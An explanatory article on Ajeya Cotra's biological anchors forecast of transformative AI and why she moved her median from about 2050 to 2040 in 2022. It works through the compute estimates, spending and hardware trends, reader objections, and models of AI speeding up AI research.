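# Why Ajeya Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040

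## How did the 2020 report arrive at a median of about 2050?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra was forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose causes include reducing risks from AI. That year she circulated a draft of the biological anchors report, often called Bio Anchors, on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used amounts of computation from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while a child grows up, as guides to the computation needed to train a very capable AI system. Then she estimated when someone could afford that much computation. The report gave a median of about 2050, meaning a 50% chance that the change would come by that year. In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

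Since the 1990s, writers such as Ray Kurzweil have forecast advanced AI by estimating how many calculations a brain performs each second and projecting the falling price of computing into the future. They expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain cost $1,000 or $10,000, which mostly gave dates between 2010 and 2030. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra objected that such forecasts leave out the cost of finding the brain's program, which may be far more than the cost of running it. In machine learning, this search is training, in which a computer adjusts a model by trial and error over an enormous number of examples. Cotra's 2020 report was the first thorough public attempt to estimate what that training would cost.

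Open Philanthropy wanted a forecast to help it decide how to spend its money. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, had written that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years (by 2036). Cotra told Filan that if there was a good case for that figure, the organisation should move money to AI risk from other causes. It could also make more specific bets, because existing institutions and techniques would quite possibly still matter when transformative AI arrived. If she had found no plausible route to it within 30 years, slower investments, such as work with high-school students, would have looked better.

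### What the report forecasts

Cotra defines transformative AI as software whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She measures that effect by economic growth. The world economy now doubles roughly every 25 years, and transformative AI would make it grow about ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years. The software could be one program or many, and it need not resemble a human mind. AI that did a great deal of useful office work and added a percentage point to annual growth would fall far short of this standard.

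Transformative AI is defined by its effects, which gives a forecaster nothing to calculate with, so Cotra took up the narrower question of when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have a transformative effect if people ran many copies of it everywhere. She pictured a virtual worker that could do anything a human can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply, though a slightly less capable model might be enough.

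The report measures computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The quantities are so large that only their order of magnitude (factor of ten) matters.

### From a brain to a training run

The calculation starts with the computing power of the human brain. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had studied this in a separate report published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His main method gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and Cotra settled on a central value of 10¹⁵. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between nerve cells), each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. The cells may also do complicated things internally, but synapses outnumber them a thousand to one, so the work inside a cell would have to take a thousand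 times as much computation as a synaptic firing to change the total much. Critics of the estimate usually suspect that the brain does much more computation somewhere else. Carlsmith looked at many candidate places and found most of them implausible.

Cotra next estimated the size of the AI model, guessing that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much material as a human processes in one second, which for reading means three or four words. The factor of ten combines two adjustments. She lowered the estimate by about one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, and raised it because human designs tend to be worse than nature's. Cameras, for example, are bulkier and costlier to make than eyes and have fewer effective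 pixels, and across several such comparisons the human product was worse by a couple of orders of magnitude. She relied more on judgement than measurement, and put a wide spread around the estimate.

The computation needed to train a model depends on its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as well as its computation per second, because the amount of training data depends on the number of parameters. Networks in 2020 used between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) reasoned from human reading speeds and reaction times that a transformative model would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second per parameter, so a model using 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly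 fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

Experiments with language models had shown that the amount of data a model needs grows fairly regularly with its size. Cotra wrote the number of training examples as K × Pᵅ, where P is the number of parameters, with central values of about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, this gives roughly 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or about two per parameter.

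The remaining ingredient is the effective horizon length: how much experience, in subjective seconds, the model needs in order to learn from one training example. A language model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once whether it was right, so its horizon is about a second. If a model spent two subjective years writing a novel and received a verdict only on the finished book, its horizon would be two years. Each example then costs tens of millions of times as much computation. The whole formula is

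training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

where F is the computation per subjective second and H is the effective horizon length.

Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem: training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed this would require a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At an optimistic 2020 price, that would have cost $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it.

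Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her case for long horizons began with how slowly neural networks learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while a human professional needs a few years. The language model GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading. A model that transformed the economy by itself would have to learn new jobs about as quickly as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand. She thought they would more likely have to train a model to be a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have produced good learners by selecting among whole lives, over generations that lasted months or years, so training might need examples of similar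 length.

Cotra also described several ways a model might need less training than this. People can immediately reward a model for steps that they know will help later. A long chain of reasoning may consist of short steps that a model can learn one at a time. Some long-range skills may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty, because its fast tactical play made up for its mediocre strategy.

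The effective horizon depends heavily on how these effects combine. In one toy calculation, Cotra assigned a fixed share of the training examples to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take decades. The effective horizon was 15 minutes with a share of 80% and 4.4 years with a share of 20%.

### The six anchors

Cotra could not settle on one horizon, so she split the range into three parts, each covering a factor of a thousand, and treated each part as a separate hypothesis. She added three more hypotheses that use biology in other ways. She called these six hypotheses about how much computation training would take with the algorithms of 2020 "anchors". An anchor's weight is the probability she gave that it correctly describes the minimum computation needed.

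| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
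| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied this figure by roughly a thousand, partly because existing models already needed far more experience than a human lifetime offers and partly because babies start with abilities that evolution gave them. She still found the result hard to believe, because AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, and if transformative AI cost only a few hundred times as much, some rich company would probably have trained it already. She therefore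 ruled out training requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime anchor and 10% under the short-horizon anchor, and had little effect on the others.

The highest estimate was based on evolution. Cotra supposed that the typical ancestor was roughly like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs around 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons first appeared. She thought it about 90% likely that this much computation or less would be enough to train transformative AI. AlphaStar's entire training run had used less computation than these ancestors performed in one second, yet its abilities went well beyond those of an early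 jellyfish.

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through genomes, not through all possible brains, and the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network that compact. She kept the anchor mainly as a guess at how much of the training would have to consist of long examples.

To divide the remaining probability, she started from the long-horizon hypothesis, which seemed to her a cautious default because it assumes no shortcuts. She gave an 80% chance that the computation it requires, or less, would be enough. Of this 80%, she put 35 points on the three anchors that require the least computation. The medium horizon got the largest single share, 30 points, because the shortcuts described above seemed likely to shorten a horizon of months to hours or days, but less likely to shorten it to seconds. She presented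 these as personal judgements on which others might reasonably differ. The last 10% covers the possibility that nothing in the table is enough, in which case she assumed no transformative AI before 2100.

### Three trends that close the gap

Even 10³¹ FLOP was far more compute than anyone could afford in 2020. The forecast therefore depends on how fast the required compute falls and how fast the amount people can afford grows. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute, collects Cotra's figures and her reasons for them.

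Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers at OpenAI had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers can't optimise directly for a goal that nobody has reached yet. She assumed a halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. That rate proved too slow, and she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

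Cotra also assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computation would then halve every two and a half years, up to a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. She said her hardware numbers were the ones most likely to be knowably mistaken, because she had not read the industry's technical forecasts or interviewed hardware experts.

The third trend is willingness to spend. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040, doubling roughly every two years. She based the later figure on what technology companies could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and a company might borrow between 10% and 50% of its market value for a sufficiently promising project. Only part of the budget would go to the final training run, because the project would also have to pay for salaries, data and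 preliminary experiments. She capped long-run spending on a single run at 1% of the annual output of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. Her precedents for this cap were the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's American output, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6%.

### One anchor, worked through to a year

The medium-horizon anchor, for example, has a middle horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Multiplying 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second by 32,000 seconds and by 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median is somewhat lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, probably because she combined whole probability distributions, while this calculation uses only their midpoints. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in every factor.

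At 2020 prices, a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost about $300,000 trillion. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Karnofsky put the cost of training such a model at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The table below applies Cotra's trends to the anchor. It assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed every three years from 2020, and that US GDP that year was $21 trillion.

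| Year | FLOP per dollar | Spending on one run | FLOP affordable | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10³⁴ |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $100 billion | 2.6 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³² |
| 2045 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $440 billion (at the cap) | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 9 × 10³¹ |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁰ | $510 billion (at the cap) | 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³¹ |

The values in the two right-hand columns cross in 2046 or 2047. In 2025 the requirement exceeds the affordable amount by a factor of more than ten million, and growth in spending closes more of that gap than either cheaper chips or better algorithms. Once spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s, the gap narrows mainly through those other two trends, which is why the more demanding anchors are reached so much later.

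This crossing also nearly explains the headline result. The three anchors that require less compute have a combined weight of 35%, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%. The overall median should therefore lie near the year in which the medium-horizon anchor's middle estimate becomes affordable. The full calculation gives 2052, a few years later, because each anchor covers a wide range of possibilities that overlaps with those of its neighbours.

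### The results

According to a visual guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, the model gives a 10% chance that the necessary computation is affordable by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. The chance is about 8% by 2030, just under 50% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. For 2036, the year Open Philanthropy was interested in, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes a best guess of 18%, above the 10% that Karnofsky had proposed.

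Cotra also ran the model with inputs at the edges of what she found reasonable. The conservative version has a median of 2090 and gives a 2% probability of transformative AI by 2036, while the aggressive version has a median of 2040 and gives 45% by 2036. Much of the difference comes from how she weighted the anchors. Her best guess put a combined 25% on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and the aggressive version put 50% on them.

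Changing the trend forecasts can move the median just as far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, predicted hardware prices, spending on the largest AI experiments and algorithmic progress. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and kept her computation requirements. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years, which moved the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090. Their forecasts are a poor replacement for hers, since spending on the largest training run had already passed their 2024 forecast when the comparison appeared in 2023. But the exercise shows how much the median depends on inputs that Cotra had studied only briefly. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points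 out that she had spent most of her time on the computation requirements.

### Affordable computation and an overall forecast

All these dates refer to when somebody could pay for one particular kind of training run. Transformative AI could come later, because developers would also need data and suitable training environments and would have to make the model reliable, and regulation or a collapse in funding could delay research. It could also come sooner. Several specialised systems might together have the effect that Cotra assigned to one model, or a model that is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others might be enough to accelerate growth.

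Because of these considerations, she thought the model probably gave too high a probability for the next few years, when researchers would have little time to overcome unforeseen obstacles, and too low a probability for the distant future, when they would have had decades to find more efficient approaches than scaling up the methods of 2020. She told Filan that this uncertainty from outside the model was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within it, where the estimates of the computation required span about 22 orders of magnitude. She guessed that the two corrections roughly cancelled around the middle of the century, and she rounded 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

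## What exactly changed in August 2022?

At the beginning of August 2022, Cotra posted new probabilities on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk discuss their ideas. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that her 2020 figures were roughly 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050. The table gives the year in which her forecast reaches each probability.

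| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Year, in her 2020 view | Year, in her 2022 view | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 | 6 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 | 10 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 | 14 |

The later dates moved furthest, so her forecast also became narrower. The gap between her 10% and 60% dates shrank from 32 years to 24.

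People who heard only about the median could easily miss the forecast's 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) announced the change on the Effective Altruism Forum the same week. A reader, Yonatan Cale, suggested adding the 15% figure to the title so that nobody would think Cotra expected the world to be fine until 2040.

These numbers are Cotra's personal judgements, not the result of rerunning her 2020 model with new inputs. In 2020 her own view was close to the model's output because no other way of thinking about the question had moved her far from it, though she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. By 2022 several other considerations had moved her away from it, and she expected the new figures to be volatile too. Her views had shifted fairly gradually over the two years, and she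 wrote the post because a couple of people had asked what she now thought and it seemed a good time to take stock.

She also described pressures that might have biased her. A big revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to revise her forecast too little. But most of the people around her already expected transformative AI soon, and an early date made her choice of career look better. For two years she had constantly heard that her forecast was too late and very rarely that it was too early, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have called it too early. She spent most of her time picturing worlds in which AI moves fast, and hardly any picturing worlds in which it moves slowly.

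### How large was the change?

For 2036, Cotra expressed the size of her revision as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable some evidence is under two competing hypotheses. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

old odds = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.18

new odds = 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.54

likelihood ratio = 0.54 / 0.18 ≈ 3

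Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. To move from 15% to 35%, Cotra must therefore have learned things that were about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

Suppose that 15 out of 100 possible worlds get transformative AI by 2036, and that what she learned would turn up in 60% of those worlds and 20% of the other 85. It would then turn up in 9 worlds with transformative AI by 2036 and 17 without it, and 9 out of 26 is about 35%. Evidence this strong is far from decisive. A second, independent batch of the same strength would have raised her probability to about 62%.

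The factor of three is approximate. If she had started from the 18% that *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes from the model, the odds ratio would be about 2.5. Her probability for 2050 rose from 50% to 60%, an odds ratio of only 1.5.

Cotra's revision reflected conclusions she had reached by thinking longer about the question, as well as what she had observed. A likelihood ratio also requires the hypothesis to stay the same, but one of her reasons for the revision was that she now pictured a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI. To the extent that she was forecasting an easier event, some of the increase in her probability comes from that change.

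The revision made little difference to Open Philanthropy's budget, although a change of this size should in principle have moved money towards AI risk and away from causes such as preventing pandemics. Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast for decisions of this kind, but it already wanted to spend more on AI risk than it did and lacked the capacity to find and assess enough grants. Cotra expected the main change in her own behaviour to be speaking more forcefully about the urgency when she tried to recruit people.

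### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Dividing each increase in probability by the number of years in the period gives the rate at which her forecast rises. The last column shows the yearly chance of transformative AI if it has not arrived before the period begins. Both columns spread the probability evenly within each period, which Cotra did not intend. For example, she thought transformative AI was more likely to arrive in the later years of the early 2030s than in the earlier ones.

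| Period | Percentage points added | Points per year | Yearly chance if it has not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 20 | 3.3 | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 15 | 3.75 | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 10 | 1 | 2.2% |

The rate halves after 2026 and then nearly triples after 2030. LessWrong commenter Daniel_Eth graphed the figures and called this dip unjustified (*All of Daniel_Eth's Comments + Replies*). He proposed lowering the 2026 figure to 5%, which makes the rate climb steadily, from 1.25 points a year to 2.5, 3.3 and 3.75. Another commenter preferred to keep the 10% but move its date to 2027 or 2028, with much the same result. Cotra agreed that the 2026 figure seemed "a bit too high" and said she was tempted to move the date this way, but warned that such intuitions could change from day to day (*All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments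 + Replies*).

Lukas_Gloor, another commenter, suggested a justification for the early bump. Many of the trends in computation might reach their limits before 2026, which would make a breakthrough most likely during the years of fast growth. This could explain a lull after 2026, but not why the rate would climb to its highest level in the late 2030s. Cotra's concession is the better answer. It barely affects her forecast, because she had mentioned the 2026 figure only in passing, to describe how her probabilities had bunched together. It matters more to anyone planning for very short timelines, as Daniel_Eth pointed out, since a few years either way could change what is worth doing.

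The drop after 2040, from 3.75 points a year to 1, is harder to dismiss. A commenter who found it surprisingly steep calculated that if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2040, Cotra would give it only a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade (10 of the remaining 50 points). The commenter's own figure was much higher. Part of the drop occurs because Cotra has already assigned half of her probability to the years up to 2040, leaving less for later years. But the last column of the table adjusts for that, and the yearly chance there still falls by about two thirds.

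Cotra replied that a period of high yearly probability followed by a longer period of lower probability might be reasonable, because AI was in the middle of a spending boom. Developers had started from a low level, so they could increase their spending on training quickly, and the chance of reaching transformative AI would grow quickly too. She did not think this could last. If transformative AI had not arrived by some point in the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep raising the amount so fast. The yearly gain in probability would then shrink, though she was not sure exactly how.

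Her 2020 model has a similar turning point, since its spending on a single training run reaches a cap in the early 2040s. She has been right about the boom so far. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that her spending forecasts were pretty close.

The commenter agreed that spending growth must eventually slow if transformative AI does not come soon, but said nobody could be confident it would slow right around 2040. Uncertainty about the date should spread the decline over many years.

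Suppose the yearly chance of transformative AI is 6.3% while the boom lasts and 2.2% afterwards, as in the table, and that the boom is equally likely to end at any time between 2035 and 2055. By a rough calculation, the chance of transformative AI during the 2040s, if it has not come earlier, would then be about 35% instead of 20%, and Cotra's total for 2050 would rise from 60% to about 67%.

Cotra had another reason to expect her probability to rise slowly in the later years. If most of the models that led her to expect transformative AI fairly soon were wrong, she would fall back on simple priors (starting probabilities that rely on little specific information), and her probability would climb to 75% very slowly. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040, those models are more likely to have been wrong, so some slowdown after 2040 makes sense whatever happens to spending. An abrupt slowdown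 is still hard to defend, and 60% by 2050 was probably a little low given her other numbers. This doesn't affect her median, because the argument concerns only the years after it. She had deliberately paid more attention to the early part of the curve, which she considered more important and easier to think about.

### Her seven reasons

Cotra listed her reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner roughly in order of importance:

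1. AI that automates most AI research and engineering might be enough, which is a lower bar than automating nearly all remote work.
2. Such a system may not need to learn new skills efficiently, so training on short tasks looks more promising.
3. Simply scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain deserves explicit weight as an anchor of its own.
4. Growing investment, and AI itself, could speed up hardware and software research beyond past trends.
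5. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, kept improving with scale and did not hit a wall.
6. On some benchmarks, AI progressed surprisingly fast compared with what forecasters had predicted.
7. A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed.

She set a few considerations against these, such as the slow commercial use of language models, but thought them a lot weaker.

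The first four reasons on Cotra's list came mostly from thinking harder about what transformative AI would need to do and how developers might build it. News about AI systems ranks lower, with deep learning's continued progress fifth and the surprising benchmark results sixth. The best-known AI releases of the period also fall outside the two years she was reviewing. OpenAI released GPT-3 a month before she finished most of the work on her report, and ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, almost four months after she posted the revision.

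She did not say how many of the ten years each reason accounted for, and the years can't be divided neatly among them because the reasons overlap. The lower bar for transformative AI reduced her estimates of both the model size and the horizon length that training would require. It also made her take short horizons more seriously in general, which is partly why she gave scaled-up language models a separate anchor.

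## Why did automating AI research become the bar that mattered?

The virtual remote worker in Cotra's 2020 report had to be able to do scientific research above all. By 2022 she thought a narrower system would be enough, one that does most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering and so makes AI progress many times faster. She thanked the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano for discussing this lower bar with her.

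Each picture is a chain of causes:

- **2020:** AI automates science. The world gains an enormous number of scientists, and technological progress feeds on itself.
- **2022:** AI automates AI research. AI progress feeds on itself and produces much better AI, which then automates science, and technological progress feeds on itself from there.

The 2022 chain has more steps, but it can begin earlier, and Cotra expected it to transform the world almost as quickly once it began. In her deliberately simple example, people would need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If automated AI developers that speed up the whole field tenfold arrive at the start of that period, the work takes one year.

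One reader of her post objected that the ability to automate AI development sounds like a "deep core of intelligence", a single ability that unlocks most others. Yet Cotra had said she did not expect progress to jump because someone stumbled on such a core. She replied that coding models already automated small parts of a researcher's work and that later models would automate more and more complex parts. This expansion could be quick without depending on a single breakthrough.

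### A smaller model and shorter training

Cotra expected that automating AI research would take an appreciably smaller model than automating all remote jobs, because one field should be easier to automate than all of them. She also thought that AI development is unusually well suited to training on short tasks, which reduces the horizon length.

Both changes have a large effect on training computation, which her formula gives as F × H × K × Pᵅ. If the model can be ten times smaller, it uses a tenth of the computation per subjective second (F) and has a tenth of the parameters (P). The number of training examples grows with P to the power 0.8, so the smaller model also needs about 6.3 times fewer. Total training computation therefore falls by a factor of about 63.

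On her 2020 trends, this makes the medium-horizon anchor's middle estimate affordable in about 2041 instead of 2046 or 2047. Also cutting the horizon (H) from 8.8 hours to one hour brings the date to about 2038, a total shift of eight or nine years. These reductions are only illustrations, since Cotra did not publish revised values for either quantity, but they are small compared with the uncertainty she had already admitted.

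### A new view of the world, or a new target?

Cotra kept her definition of transformative AI but changed the system whose arrival she was trying to date. An AI that can do AI research would arrive before an AI scientist in any case, so part of her revision could reflect this change rather than an expectation of faster progress.

Her own example separates the change in what a forecaster expects from the change in target. A forecaster expects an AI researcher in some year and an AI scientist ten years later, then realises that the AI researcher will speed up the field. The forecaster now expects the AI scientist sooner. The forecast moves earlier by any remaining gap only if the forecaster also changes the target from the AI scientist to the AI researcher.

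| Speed-up from the AI researcher | Years until the AI scientist | Years gained from the new view | Years gained only by changing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 times | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 times | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 times | 1 | 9 | 1 |

With the tenfold speed-up that Cotra imagined, nearly all of the shift reflects a change in what she expects to happen, but with a twofold speed-up, half of it comes from changing what counts as transformative AI. The case for her lower bar therefore depends on her claim about acceleration, and a reader who doubts that claim should not treat her 2040 median as a date for explosive economic growth.

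Even once AI can do a scientist's work, more has to happen before it transforms the economy. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that automating AI research closes only one of the loops needed for AI to make more AI. The software runs on chips, the chips come from factories, and the factories depend on other machines and raw materials. She thought that AI able to beat the best human experts at remote work might run that whole chain through robots within a year or two, but she was very unsure how hard this would be. If she is right, the relabelling shifts her forecast by a few years at most.

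### Letting AI speed up the trends

The fourth reason on Cotra's list is related to the first. Her 2020 report extended past trends in hardware, algorithms and spending as if they would continue at much the same pace regardless of what AI could do. Shulman pointed out that these trends depend on investment, which in turn depends on AI. If AI products make money, companies will invest more in chip and algorithm research than the historical trend implies. AI that falls short of transformative may also do some of the research, raising the total effort beyond what hiring more people could achieve.

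Tom Davidson did the research that developed this idea. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published his report on how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to all of them. He started from a simple identity:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Here "software" means the quality of the training algorithms. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten with 2020 algorithms, software has improved tenfold. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. AI can raise all three. It can do research on algorithms and chips, and it can increase the money available for training by growing the economy.

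Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then simulated how long developers would take to get from one to the other. In his best-guess scenario, this took about 12 years with rising human investment but no help from AI, and about five years if AI took over research tasks as it improved. When he also allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, including the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, the median was about three years.

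Davidson's simulation uses a standard economic model in which the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest, so research does not simply speed up in proportion to the tasks automated. In the extreme case, if people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed and no other work can substitute for it, research as a whole can never go more than ten times faster, however fast the AI is.

Davidson's model gave a median of 2043 for AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gave for Cotra's original model. He kept her estimates of the training computation required, so the difference does not come from a lower requirement. Automated research explains only part of it, because he also allowed larger maximum spending and considered that developers might use enormous amounts of computation to run AI systems as well as to train them. The simulation leaves out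 some causes of delay, such as shortages of data and the time companies take to deploy what they build.

Cotra had already drawn on Davidson's work when she revised her forecast, so his 2043 is not independent support for her 2040. It does help in judging the size of her revision. Davidson's date moved ten years earlier with the training requirements unchanged. Cotra accepted much the same feedback, lowered the requirements and added five more reasons, yet her date also moved by ten years, so she seems to have given each reason only partial weight.

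### Is computation the real limit?

Another commenter disputed the assumption that human labour is the bottleneck in AI research. Researchers have to test their ideas on computers, and frontier work often takes a lot of computation. The commenter noted that the benchmark results Cotra had found surprisingly fast came mostly from simple, familiar techniques combined with massive computation. Automating all the human work in that process would not make the computers run faster. Labour does limit the design of better chips and of specialised software for large training runs, but AI has less published material to learn from in those areas.

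This is the most serious objection to the lower bar, and economists have a standard way to put numbers on it. Suppose the pace of software progress depends on labour and experimental computation together:

software progress = labourᵃ × computationᵇ, where a + b = 1

In her November 2026 post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra treats the two inputs, labour and computation for experiments, as about equally important, so a is 0.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has used 0.55. The table shows how much faster software improves if AI multiplies the labour while the computation stays the same.

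| Labour multiplied by | Software progress, a = 0.5 | Software progress, a = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 2 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 12.6 times |

Researchers who work ten times faster therefore make software progress only about three times faster. In Cotra's 2022 example, the field as a whole moved ten times as fast. That would take roughly a hundred times as much labour, and more if part of the field's progress comes from bigger training runs rather than better software.

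A hundredfold increase is conceivable because developers can copy AI workers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that soon after AI can do all the work in AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones.

The formula favours Cotra's argument in one respect, though, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of computation. The commenter described something closer to a hard limit, where ideas pile up untested once the computers are busy. Nobody has observed AI research with a hundred times the labour and the same computers, so historical data can't be used to tell whether returns to labour would diminish gradually at that scale or hit a hard limit. Better judgement about which experiments to run would raise the limit, and so would software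 that reduces the computation each experiment needs.

### Do the small improvements run out?

Cotra had pointed out that machine learning offers AI a well-defined space to search, made up of small changes to network designs and training methods. A third commenter agreed that brute-force search there would produce progress, probably a lot, but asked why that progress would be explosive. The easy gains from small changes may run out. A new learning algorithm that needs far less data might be enough for explosive progress, but the search for one is much less well defined and looks more like ordinary science.

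Forethought examined whether the feedback loop can overcome diminishing returns when the stock of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If that doubled effort produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, each doubling comes sooner than the last and progress accelerates. If it produces less than one, progress slows down.

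To estimate the returns, Forethought compared the past growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. It estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled about every six months, and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would make the loop accelerate. But the computers available for experiments also multiplied over those years, and they account for some of the progress. Counting only the researchers overstates how productive their work was, which biases the estimate towards an explosion.

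The same analysis partly supports the commenter. Across algorithms of all kinds, not only those used in AI, nearly half of the families studied had barely gained efficiency on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled their efficiency in under a year on average. Fast progress in a field may not last. Forethought also acknowledged that training a new generation of AI can take months, which would slow the loop, though more efficient algorithms could shorten training too.

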